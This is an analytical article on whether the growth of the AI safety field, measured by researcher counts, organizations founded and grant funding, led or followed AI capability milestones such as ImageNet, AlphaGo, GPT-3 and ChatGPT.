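# The Timing of AI Safety's Growth Against AI Capability Milestones

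## What is being timed and how the answer could come out

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, especially catastrophic harm. In 2014 two institutes did almost all of this work: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) estimates that they spent a total of $1.75 million that year. By 2025 more than a thousand people worked in the field full-time. Over the same period AI went from naming the object in a photograph to writing computer programs. The question is whether the field grew ahead of new AI abilities, in response to them, or at its own pace.

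The best-known dates suggest that AI safety grew ahead of AI capabilities. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. In 2015 many AI researchers signed an open letter that called for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, came later. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) traces the line of such models back to 2018.

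Most of the growth, though, came after those models. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, lists a five-year, $55 million grant in 2019 from the foundation Open Philanthropy to a single new research center. That is $11 million a year, about six times what FHI and MIRI together had spent in 2014. The growth in papers came later still. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 survey of every paper that the three main machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019, found 2,328 on AI safety, 95% of them from 2023 or later. The field therefore appears to have anticipated AI progress if it is dated by its founding texts, but to have reacted to that progress if it is dated by its output.

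### Two meanings of AI safety

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) found no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the field. Two definitions matter for timing. The narrow one covers work by people and organizations that say they aim to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The broad one covers any research on making AI systems aligned (pursuing the goals people intend), understandable, robust or hard to misuse, whoever does it.

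In the narrow sense, "AI safety" refers to a community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces that community to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to older writing on existential risk. AI Impacts used this sense when it counted money going to projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field pointed out. Its count left out computer scientists who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons.

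ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, counts AI safety research in the broad sense. Its definition covers research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, once they are in use. This includes work on explainability, biased training data and systems that fail on unfamiliar inputs. ETO labeled sample articles by hand, then built a classifier to apply the definition to a very large collection of scholarly articles. *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, while the conference survey found 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023. The survey covered only three conferences, which explains some of the gap, but it also put work on reliability, explainability and fairness into separate classes.

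The broad count doesn't include everything in the narrow one. ETO's definition ordinarily excludes research agendas and tends to exclude public policy papers, so it would leave out a good part of what the self-described safety organizations produce.

People have also stretched the term "AI safety" beyond existential risk to matters such as bias, Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported. Some in the field criticize this and others praise it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the broader use. They would include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, partly because a field's boundaries affect which research gets priority and which experts policymakers hear. A broad definition may be right as policy, but it makes the field's growth harder to time, since a count of AI safety research can rise when researchers adopt the name for work they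 were already doing.

The choice of definition can shift the apparent start of growth by most of a decade. AI Impacts dated the growth from the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Its spending estimates, which begin in 2014 and so can't show an earlier start, roughly double in 2015 and again in 2016. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on safety in the broad sense. They found rising numbers from 2016, which they assumed was partly due to the spread of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, an old engineering concern that few readers of Bostrom would have had in mind. In the conference survey, safety's share of papers stayed at or below 1% until 2022, and the steepest rise came between 2023 and 2024.

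Growth also depends on who did the work. Safety organizations or their funders backed 5 of the 9 conference papers from 2019, and 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked. Papers with such backing multiplied by 30 and papers without it by about 200, so the broad field grew faster than the narrow one. These multiples are very rough because they start from four or five papers, but the difference is large enough to matter.

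### The milestones

A capability milestone is a dated public demonstration that an AI system can do something AI could not do before. AI safety's growth is usually compared against these milestones.

| Month and year | Milestone | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | ImageNet result | A neural network could name the objects in photographs far more accurately than any rival method. |
| December 2013 | DeepMind's Atari player | One learning method could teach itself several video games from the picture on the screen. |
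| March 2016 | AlphaGo | A program could beat one of the world's best players at Go, a board game long thought too complex for computers. |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | A language model could take on new tasks from a few written examples, with no retraining. |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Anyone could hold a useful conversation with an AI system. |
| September 2024 | First reasoning models (OpenAI's o1) | A model that worked through a problem at length before answering did much better at mathematics and programming. |
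| February 2025 and through 2026 | Coding agents | AI systems could write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision. |

Not all of these milestones broke with what came before, but the ImageNet result did. In this yearly contest, a program makes five guesses at the object in each photograph and errs if all five are wrong. According to slides from ImageNet (2012), the best error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, then fell to 16% in 2012. The winning team, from the University of Toronto, reached 15.3% with extra training data, while the runner-up's error rate was 26.2%.

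GPT-3 looks different because it extended an existing trend. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, but Brown and colleagues placed it at the end of a series that had already grown from 100 million to 17 billion. They also cited evidence that prediction error falls smoothly as models grow. Someone who had followed this trend had grounds to expect much of GPT-3 before its release, so for them the milestone falls before May 2020, or there is no single milestone.

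The Atari result raises the opposite problem, because the ability took years to mature. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used the same network design and settings for seven games and beat a human expert on three. Success across a set of 57 games came only in 2020, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). By contrast, Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol came a decade sooner than many had predicted. Hassabis ran DeepMind, which built the program, so he had an incentive to say this. Surprise still matters to timing, because a result that everyone expected gives people no new reason to change jobs or donate money.

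ChatGPT barely fits the definition. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a sibling of InstructGPT, a model the company already had, and the larger novelty was free public access. According to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), it became the fastest-growing technology product in history up to then after its release on November 30, 2022. If safety work jumped afterwards, the cause could be public exposure to AI rather than new AI capabilities. Coding agents improved release by release and have no single date, so any before-and-after comparison depends on the date chosen.

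### Four patterns

The size of the AI safety field can be plotted by year, with a vertical line at the date of a milestone. The field's growth could relate to that milestone in four ways.

- Growth leads. The safety line steepens to the left of the mark and crosses it without bending again. People acted on a forecast, or for reasons that had nothing to do with the coming result.
- Growth follows. The line keeps its old slope up to the mark and steepens some way to the right of it.
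- Growth ignores the milestone. The slope is the same on both sides, whatever AI as a whole is doing.
- Both rise on a shared trend. The line doesn't bend at the mark here either, but it climbs in step with AI as a whole, so safety's share of AI research or spending stays level.

The last two patterns look identical at a single milestone, and telling them apart requires a second line showing the size of AI research as a whole. A shared trend might look like the one in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, where safety articles grew 315% between 2017 and 2022 but still made up only about 2% of AI research. A year later, ETO reported growth of 312% between 2018 and 2023 and again a share of about 2%. This is weak evidence that the share stayed level, because 1.6% and 2.4% both round to 2%. In the conference survey, the share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, which a shared trend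 cannot explain. How the field is defined can therefore determine which pattern appears and when growth seems to start.

The order of events does not prove what caused AI safety to grow. Growth after a milestone may come from money promised before it, and growth before a milestone may come from people who saw it coming. Statistical tests and records of what funders and researchers said at the time therefore matter too.

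*Timeline of AI safety*, for example, divides the field's recent history at 2013 and late 2022. The later break is there because of ChatGPT's release. The earlier one falls just after the ImageNet result, but the developments listed under it are mostly institutional: MIRI took its present name and grew, new organizations opened, and the field moved away from transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology.

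### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is a total at a given moment, such as the number of people who work in the field. A flow is what arrives over a period, such as the people hired or the papers published in a year. The same change looks much bigger in a flow than in a stock. Suppose a field of 400 people usually adds 50 a year, and after some milestone it adds 100 instead. Hiring has doubled, but the field ends the year with 500 people instead of 450, a difference of 11% that is easy to miss on a graph of head count. A chart of papers per year and a chart of total staff can therefore seem inconsistent about the effect of a milestone when both are accurate.

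The response lag is the time between a milestone and when its effect can appear in a given series. Web search volume can change within a day. A conference paper takes months to write and review, and a new institute has to raise money before it can hire anyone.

The lag between awarding a grant and spending it can mislead. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter, awarded a round of grants for safety research. AI Impacts assumed that the recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% of it in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Total spending on AI safety doubled in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's victory, but donors had committed part of that money before the match, so that part was not a response to it. DeepMind's safety team also grew in 2016, mostly at the very end of the year, and that part of the increase could in principle be a response.

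Lags also make "growth follows" too easy to claim. If an effect may appear one to three years after a milestone, which is reasonable for hiring and grants, then more than three quarters of the months from October 2013 to December 2026 fall inside at least one window for the milestones in the table. Growth that began in a random month would therefore usually seem to follow a milestone. A convincing case needs a bend at the right delay for the particular series, and preferably no similar bends in quiet stretches, such as the two years from spring 2019.

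### Why steady growth looks like a jump

Even if AI progress had no effect on a field's growth, the field could seem to take off after a milestone. If a field starts with 20 people and grows by 25% a year for ten years, its yearly totals, rounded to whole people, are 20, 25, 31, 39, 49, 61, 76, 95, 119, 149 and 186. The field adds 41 people in the first five years and 125 in the last five.

If a milestone occurs at year seven and has no effect, the field keeps growing 25% a year and doubling about every three years, as it did before. But it gains 75 people in the seven years before the milestone and 91 in the three years after, so the line on an ordinary graph looks nearly flat before the milestone and steep after it.

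A logarithmic scale solves this problem. Equal vertical distances on it represent equal multiples, so a rise from 20 to 40 is as tall as a rise from 100 to 200. Steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, which would bend if a milestone changed the growth rate.

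## Counts of researchers and organizations

There is no yearly census of AI safety staff, which would settle much of the timing question. The usual figures come from two counts that Stephen McAleese posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, websites where many people in the field discuss their work. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) put the field at about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount of part-time work. About 300 did technical research, and the rest worked on governance, policy and similar matters. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) raised the total to about 1,100, of which 600 were technical and 500 non-technical.

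Taken at face value, the two counts imply that the field nearly tripled in three years. But they aren't enough to determine when the growth began, and McAleese's figures for all the other years depend on an assumption about how organizations grow.

### How McAleese made the counts

For the 2022 count, McAleese listed organizations and estimated how many people at each worked full-time on safety. Staff pages were the best evidence, but McAleese also asked people who worked at the organizations, counted safety publications' authors and looked at LinkedIn. A row called "Other" added 80 technical researchers, mostly independents, students and trainees who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. The lists came to 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, or 363 in all, which McAleese rounded up to 400. McAleese also gave a range of 140 to 761, calculated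 by separately adding up the organizations' low guesses and high guesses. This range is too wide unless all the guesses were wrong in the same direction.

The 2025 count used a similar method on a much longer list. McAleese found organizations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, then visited their websites. He described each final staff number as an intuitive guess based on the team page, LinkedIn and the organization's output. He counted 70 technical organizations with 629 FTEs, of which 67 with 604 FTEs were still active, and 49 non-technical organizations with 500 FTEs. The published tables list slightly fewer organizations, 69 technical and 45 non-technical.

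Some of the increase between the counts comes from listing more organizations. Roughly 260 of the 1,093 active FTEs in the 2025 tables worked at organizations that had opened by 2022 but were missing from the 2022 lists, although the "Other" row may have covered some of these people. The definition also widened from the one McAleese used in 2022, which was work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. The 2025 lists include broad policy institutes, such as AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and companies that sell AI security.

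McAleese counted 4 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2022 and 25 in 2025. A staff member there commented that perhaps a quarter of the 25 worked on the governance of transformative AI, which would be about 6 people. On that reading, nearly all of the center's apparent growth came from a change in who was counted.

### The fitted curves

McAleese plotted the field's size for every year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted curves to the points. The number of technical organizations grew 24% a year, and their staff grew 21%. McAleese judged from the graphs that technical growth was slow until about 2020 and rapid afterwards, and that non-technical growth sped up around 2023.

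These descriptions don't fit together well. Steady growth of 24% a year has no turning point, so the rapid rise "around 2020" may only reflect the graph's scale. For the non-technical field, McAleese found that a straight line fit well but also reported growth of about 30% a year. A straight line adds the same number each year, which makes its percentage growth fall over time, so the 30% can only be some kind of average.

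In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS, a program that trains safety researchers, gave a similar growth rate of 25% a year for working researchers. His figure may not be independent of McAleese's, because he supplied McAleese with data on organizations.

### The backcast problem

McAleese didn't have staff numbers for most past years, and estimated the yearly totals from present figures. The 2025 version counts each organization at its present size from the year it opened. The 2022 version treated each one as having grown steadily from zero.

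For an organization that opened in 2015 and had 10 staff in 2025, the 2025 method counts 10 staff in every year from 2015 on. The 2022 method counts none in 2015, 5 in 2020, 7 in 2022 and 10 in 2025. If the organization actually had 3 staff until ChatGPT came out and hired the other 7 in 2023, the 2025 method would place those 7 hires in 2015, and the 2022 method would spread them over the decade. Backcasts of this kind therefore cannot detect hiring by existing organizations in response to a milestone, however large the response was.

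The choice between the two methods matters a great deal for the whole field. Applying each to the technical organizations in the 2025 table gives these totals:

| Year | FTEs if each organization always had its present size | FTEs if each organization grew steadily from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 22 |
| 2020 | 154 | 70 |
| 2022 | 386 | 132 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |

If each organization has stayed the same size since its founding, the field added 232 FTEs from 2020 to 2022 and 218 from 2022 to 2025, so slightly more than half the growth since 2020 came by the year of ChatGPT's release. If each organization grew steadily from zero, the field added 62 FTEs and then 472, so almost nine tenths of the growth came after that year. Both columns use the same organizations, founding dates and present staff numbers.

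The constant-size method overstates the number of people in the early years. A LessWrong commenter objected that the graph showed about 50 FTEs for 2015, though they remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI that year. McAleese agreed that the figure was too high and gave Google DeepMind as an example. It is listed with 30 FTEs and a founding year of 2010, so the method counts 30 people working on safety there from 2010 onward. McAleese suggested that assuming steady growth might be more realistic, but would be wrong for organizations that grow quickly and then level off.

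The method also explains why the 2025 graph showed more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, when the 2022 graph had shown fewer than 50. Another commenter suspected that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, which would mean the true present total was also higher, perhaps by 50–100%. McAleese replied that the new list was longer and the staffing assumption had changed. The changed assumption is enough to account for the 2016 difference, because the longer 2025 list gives only about 26 FTEs for that year if steady growth from zero is assumed instead. The upward revision is therefore poor evidence of a present undercount, though there is better evidence for one.

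Inflating the counts for early years also makes growth look slower. Technical staff grew 28% a year in the 2022 count but 21% in the 2025 count, even though McAleese found 604 technical FTEs in 2025, more than the 484 predicted by the 2022 curve.

Estimates made at the time don't have this problem. McAleese collected several for technical researchers: about 50 in 2020, according to a Vox article, fewer than 100 in 2021, and between 100 and 200 in 2022. These estimates used different definitions and were probably based on rough impressions. Together, though, they imply that the field at least doubled between 2020 and 2022, which would mean that fast growth began before ChatGPT. They are also well below the constant-size totals, which are about three times the Vox figure for 2020.

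### Who is missing

Company safety teams are probably the largest gap. The 2025 tables list 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 40 at Google DeepMind and 25 at OpenAI, including both technical and non-technical staff. Several readers thought some of these numbers were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40 people. McAleese estimated team sizes partly from published research and counted only full-time safety teams, which left out staff who split their time.

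The estimates from 2026 are higher but rough. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports the column's figure as roughly 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including about 200 at OpenAI. McAleese counted 105 at the first three companies and had no entry for xAI, whose team was only two or three people. The gap is too large to be recent hiring alone. As Mentat points out, the column's measure has no clear definition, so it may include safety work that McAleese left out.

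The table also undercounts university researchers. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley commented that the center had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. The same researcher argued that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organizations, and so missed academics who work on safety but don't call it that. The list also lacked many Chinese groups. McAleese accepted the general point.

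The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument for a much larger total in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. The article gives 80,000 Hours' own 2022 estimate as about 300 people and says a few thousand now work on major risks from AI. It doesn't show how it reached the second figure, but 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) gives it some support. That article reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from one training organization, BlueDot Impact, now have full-time AI safety jobs. If McAleese's count of 1,100 were complete, almost everyone in the field would have taken a BlueDot course. Either the field is much larger than 1,100, or 80,000 Hours counts jobs that McAleese would not.

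An undercount distorts the timing of growth only if the share it misses changes. A count that always misses half the field still gives the right growth rate and the right date for any change in that rate. Papers from outside the safety organizations have multiplied faster than papers with their backing, which suggests that McAleese's lists miss more of the research now than they did in 2019. If so, they understate recent growth.

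Leaving out organizations that have since closed makes the early field look smaller than it was, while the constant-size method makes it look larger in the same years. The 2025 technical list includes only three that closed: FHI, the technical side of MIRI and a research group at New York University. Encultured AI, a company with two researchers in the 2022 count, is absent from the 2025 list. Others that opened and closed between 2010 and 2022 may be missing from both.

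### Organizations founded per year

Founding dates are more useful for timing because they don't require guessing past staff numbers. They also capture much of the technical field's growth. Twenty technical organizations appear in both of McAleese's counts. Without Anthropic and Apart Research, they had 176 researchers in the 2022 list and 178 in the 2025 list, which counts closed organizations at their last size. Most of these 18 organizations changed little in size, or their changes offset one another. Organizations that opened after 2022 had about 240 FTEs by 2025.

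The published tables give the following numbers of new organizations. Six organizations appear in both lists because they do both kinds of work or moved from one to the other, so adding the columns would count them twice.

| Year | New technical organizations | Technical total to date | New non-technical organizations | Non-technical total to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
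| 2010 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2011 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2012 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2013 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2014 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 2015 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 2016 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2017 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| 2018 | 2 | 13 | 4 | 14 |
| 2019 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 17 |
| 2020 | 3 | 16 | 2 | 19 |
| 2021 | 9 | 25 | 2 | 21 |
| 2022 | 14 | 39 | 4 | 25 |
| 2023 | 10 | 49 | 7 | 32 |
| 2024 | 15 | 64 | 11 | 43 |
| 2025 (to September) | 5 | 69 | 2 | 45 |

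The number of technical organizations grew faster after 2020 than steady exponential growth would explain. It rose from 3 in 2010 to 16 in 2020, or about 18% a year, and then to 64 by 2024 (ignoring closures), or about 41% a year.

Defunct organizations missing from the list can't explain an increase this large. The list has 6 technical organizations founded from 2017 to 2020 and 48 founded from 2021 to 2024. If the founding rate had actually been level, the list would have to be missing 42 organizations from the earlier period. Some are surely missing, but 42 is far more than all the technical organizations McAleese found in 2022.

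The jump in 2021 came the year after GPT-3 and well before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, though the timing alone doesn't establish why particular founders started then. The number of technical organizations founded each year hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, averaging 11.5 in 2021 and 2022 and 12.5 in 2023 and 2024. These counts don't depend on how many people each organization employed, so the backcast problem doesn't affect them. They cover only new organizations, and existing ones may have hired much faster after ChatGPT.

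A few of the founding dates are wrong or doubtful, which matters most where the numbers are small. In the 2022 count, McAleese described the founding years of three university groups as rough guesses, and one of these, for Sam Bowman's group at New York University, changed from 2020 to 2022 in the later list. The 2025 table lists the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague as founded in 2023, but the 2022 count already included it with two researchers. The rise after 2020 would still appear if the dates of a few organizations shifted by a year or two.

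The evidence for the smaller peak in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, is much weaker. Two of its five entries are university groups whose dates are guesses. A third is OpenAI, which announced its founding in December 2015, three months before the match.

The drop in 2025 is also doubtful. A reader of the 2025 count thought the curves had begun to flatten, and McAleese replied that the data stopped in September. Five technical organizations founded in nine months is still slower than 15 in a year, but new organizations are hard to find until they have a website and published work.

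Foundings of non-technical organizations, by contrast, rose after ChatGPT, from an average of 3 a year in 2021 and 2022 to 9 a year in 2023 and 2024. Three government bodies, the British and American AI safety institutes and the European AI Office, account for 85 of the 184 FTEs at the 18 non-technical organizations listed as founded in 2023 or 2024. One of the 18, MIRI, opened in 2000 but is listed under 2024 because it turned from technical research to advocacy.

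## Grants and spending by year

The main problem with head counts is that past years have to be guessed from present ones. Counting money avoids this because most grants have an amount and a date. But nobody has published one consistent series from 2014 to 2026. Seb Farquhar estimated the field's spending from 2014 to 2017 in a guest post for AI Impacts. McAleese, who also made the staff counts, added up grants through 2024 in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, reported totals for 2024 to 2026 in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

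The three sets of figures can't safely be joined into one line that climbs from under $2 million to over $1 billion, because the figures for 2024 are inconsistent. McAleese put that year's AI safety grants from all the funders he tracked at about $111 million, while Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million by itself.

### Spending from 2014 to 2017

Farquhar counted spending on AI safety in the narrow sense and tried to assign it to the year people did the work, rather than the year a donor announced the grant. His totals were $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

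Most of the 2015 increase came from MIRI and the first safety researchers at companies. The 2016 increase came mostly from the Future of Life Institute's grants and more hiring by companies. By then, more than 50 organizations had some kind of AI safety program.

Company hiring may exaggerate the growth in spending. Farquhar assumed that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year, and noted that someone who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much as before. Several key researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind or OpenAI. Still, company hiring explains only part of the increase. By Farquhar's estimates, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had at most seven full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016. Seven researchers would have cost $2.1 million for a full year, less than the $3.3 million rise in the field's total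 spending, and most of DeepMind's had only just arrived.

Farquhar made the 2017 figure in February of that year and called it a very loose guess. It leaves out the Future of Life Institute's next round of grants and a planned center under Yoshua Bengio. The estimates of actual spending therefore end in 2016.

### Award dates and spending dates

The 2016 total depends heavily on how Farquhar dated the Future of Life Institute's grants. The institute awarded them in 2015, after Elon Musk gave it $10 million. Farquhar assigned 37% of the grant money to 2016, 31% to 2017 and the rest to later years, to allow for the months that money usually takes to get through university bureaucracies.

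If the grants came to $7 million, recipients would have spent $2.59 million in 2016 and $2.17 million in 2017. The table compares Farquhar's totals with the totals if the whole $7 million were counted in 2015 and nothing else changed.

| Year | Grants dated by spending ($ millions) | Grants dated by award ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2015 | 3.28 | 10.28 |
| 2016 | 6.56 | 3.97 |
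| 2017 (forecast) | 10.5 | 8.33 |

AI safety funding doubled in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, if it is counted in the year it was spent. If it is counted in the year it was awarded, it grew almost sixfold in 2015 and then fell by more than half in 2016. Award dates are closer to donors' decisions, so they are better for asking whether a milestone changed donors' minds, while spending dates are better for comparing funding with staff numbers or papers.

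Some grant money is awarded but never spent. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX started the charitable FTX Future Fund in February 2022, and McAleese estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's advisers resigned, and Fortune (2022) reported that they believed the fund would be unable to honor most of its current grants. FTX later tried to recover money it had already paid out. According to GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers*, FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had given $6.5 million to one nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. McAleese left out grants made after August 1, 2022, because recipients had to return many of them, but warned that $32 million could still be too high.

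### Grants through 2024

McAleese used the funders' own grant records and counted grants for work on risks from advanced AI. Coefficient Giving also funds the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, so McAleese subtracted that money from Coefficient Giving's total to avoid counting it twice. The table shows his figures for the largest funds. The 2022 figures come from an earlier version of the overview.

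| Fund | 2022 ($ millions) | 2023 ($ millions) | 2024 ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) | 73 | 46 | 63.6 |
| FTX Future Fund | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 7 | 30 | 13.2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 5 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Total | 117 | 80.3 | 80.8 |

The other $30 million in McAleese's $111 million for 2024 came from sources such as the US National Science Foundation, which gave $10 million, and a grant program at OpenAI, which gave $9.9 million. Counting these sources only in 2024 would make funding appear to rise that year, although the main funds' total did not. That total fell 31% from 2022 to 2023 and stayed about the same in 2024. Excluding FTX, it hardly changed over the three years.

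These totals exclude company safety teams. McAleese estimated that four companies spent about $32 million a year on them (range $19 million to $54 million). He multiplied estimated team sizes by typical salaries, then doubled the result to cover other costs. This single estimate gives the rough scale of company spending but can't show when it grew.

McAleese cites two older figures for the years between Farquhar's estimates and the table. 80,000 Hours put spending by the effective altruism movement at about $40 million in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk at $10 million to $50 million in 2020. Spending had clearly grown a great deal since 2016, but Ord's range is too wide to tell whether it rose or fell in 2020, the year GPT-3 was released.

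### Years that depend on one grant

McAleese found that Coefficient Giving's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, while its median grant was about $257,000. A few large grants therefore account for much of the money, and the yearly total depends on when they are awarded. In 2021, for example, the foundation awarded $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The grant covered five years, but a count by award date assigns all of it to 2021.

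The 2019 grant of $55 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also over five years, is a more extreme case. It exceeds 80,000 Hours' total estimate for 2019, so 80,000 Hours must have spread the grant over several years or excluded at least part of it. A series that counted all $55 million in 2019 would probably peak that year and fall in 2020, just as GPT-3 appeared. Counting $11 million a year instead would shrink or remove the peak.

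It is also unclear how much of CSET's grant belongs in the series, since the center works on security and technology policy more broadly.

In 2021, the Future of Life Institute received an even larger gift, cryptocurrency worth $665 million. McAleese left it off his chart of yearly funding. The gift was more than eight times what the main funds gave in 2023, so including it would make 2021 look like the whole field's turning point.

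### Commitments from 2024 to 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and helping them enter the field). In 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The foundation's commitments doubled in 2025 and were set to nearly triple in 2026. This is the best evidence of acceleration in any of the funding series, because a single funder reported all three years together and in the same terms. However, the figures count money promised rather than money spent. Most of the grants over $20 million that the foundation has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks, including those from AI, date from 2026, and several of them cover more than one year.

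The largest grant, at $160 million, is for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The three grants total about $300 million, much of which the recipients will spend after 2026.

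Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of $68 million. If this is the first of three yearly payments, counting the full commitment in 2026 would show three times as much money as Epoch AI has to spend from the grant in its first year.

### Different figures for one funder

Estimates of Coefficient Giving's support for AI safety in 2024 range from $28 million to $168 million. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* gives the lowest figure, but it covered only technical grants in the public database and appeared before the year ended. McAleese estimated $63.6 million, and the highest figure comes from the foundation itself.

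Part of the gap comes from money that other donors give on the foundation's advice. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, by the foundation's chief executive, says that the public database generally leaves this money out (Berger, 2025). Across all causes, donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation's main funder, supplied about 15% of the money the foundation raised or directed in 2024. If their share was the same for AI safety, they supplied about $25 million, or about a quarter of the $104 million gap between McAleese's figure and the foundation's.

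Much of the rest is probably field-building. Coefficient Giving funds this through a separate program that also covers other global catastrophic risks, so a search of the database for AI grants can easily miss it. McAleese updated his figures in January 2025 and may also have missed grants from late 2024 that the foundation had not yet published.

Combining McAleese's figures with the foundation's own would show a jump in giving that did not happen. McAleese puts the foundation's 2023 giving at $46 million, while the foundation reports $168 million for 2024, so giving would appear to have almost quadrupled in a year. McAleese's figures for both years show a 38% rise, to a level still below that of 2022.

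Outside totals can also be higher than a funder's own, so no simple correction would make the series match. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grantmakers, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at $400 million, while the foundation's own figure is $351 million. The $400 million is the sum of public grants from two of the foundation's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

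The crowdfunding platform Manifund has since built a database that combines more than 20 sources of grant records, which may eventually make a single series possible. For now, according to the notes to Manifund's *Trace*, AI assigns most of the labels that separate AI safety from other causes, and the totals for funders that don't report their grants are guesses.

### A critic's total

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has added up the field's funding to criticize its influence. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that, according to Weiss-Blatt, a few wealthy donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. They included Bankman-Fried, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new total of about $2.9 billion.

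Weiss-Blatt's new total combines past grants, transfers and projections, so it can't show when money was given, though it may be a reasonable way to show how much money a small group of donors controls. Adding transfers to grants can count the same money twice. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund got about 40% of its money from Coefficient Giving in 2022 and then granted that money to others. Projections add money that no one has yet committed. So the difference between the new total and the earlier one doesn't measure what donors gave in the eleven months between them.

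### When money accelerated and when it stalled

Funding for AI safety at least doubled between 2014 and 2016, whether the Future of Life Institute's grants are counted when it awarded them or when recipients spent them. Growth continued after 2016, but the estimates are too rough and the grants too uneven to tell in which years it sped up.

Philanthropic funding stalled in 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT's release. In July 2023 McAleese projected that the main funders would give about 30% less that year than in 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, written later in 2023, agreed that a decline was likely but questioned its size, because McAleese's projection for Open Philanthropy seemed too low. McAleese's later figures show a 31% fall.

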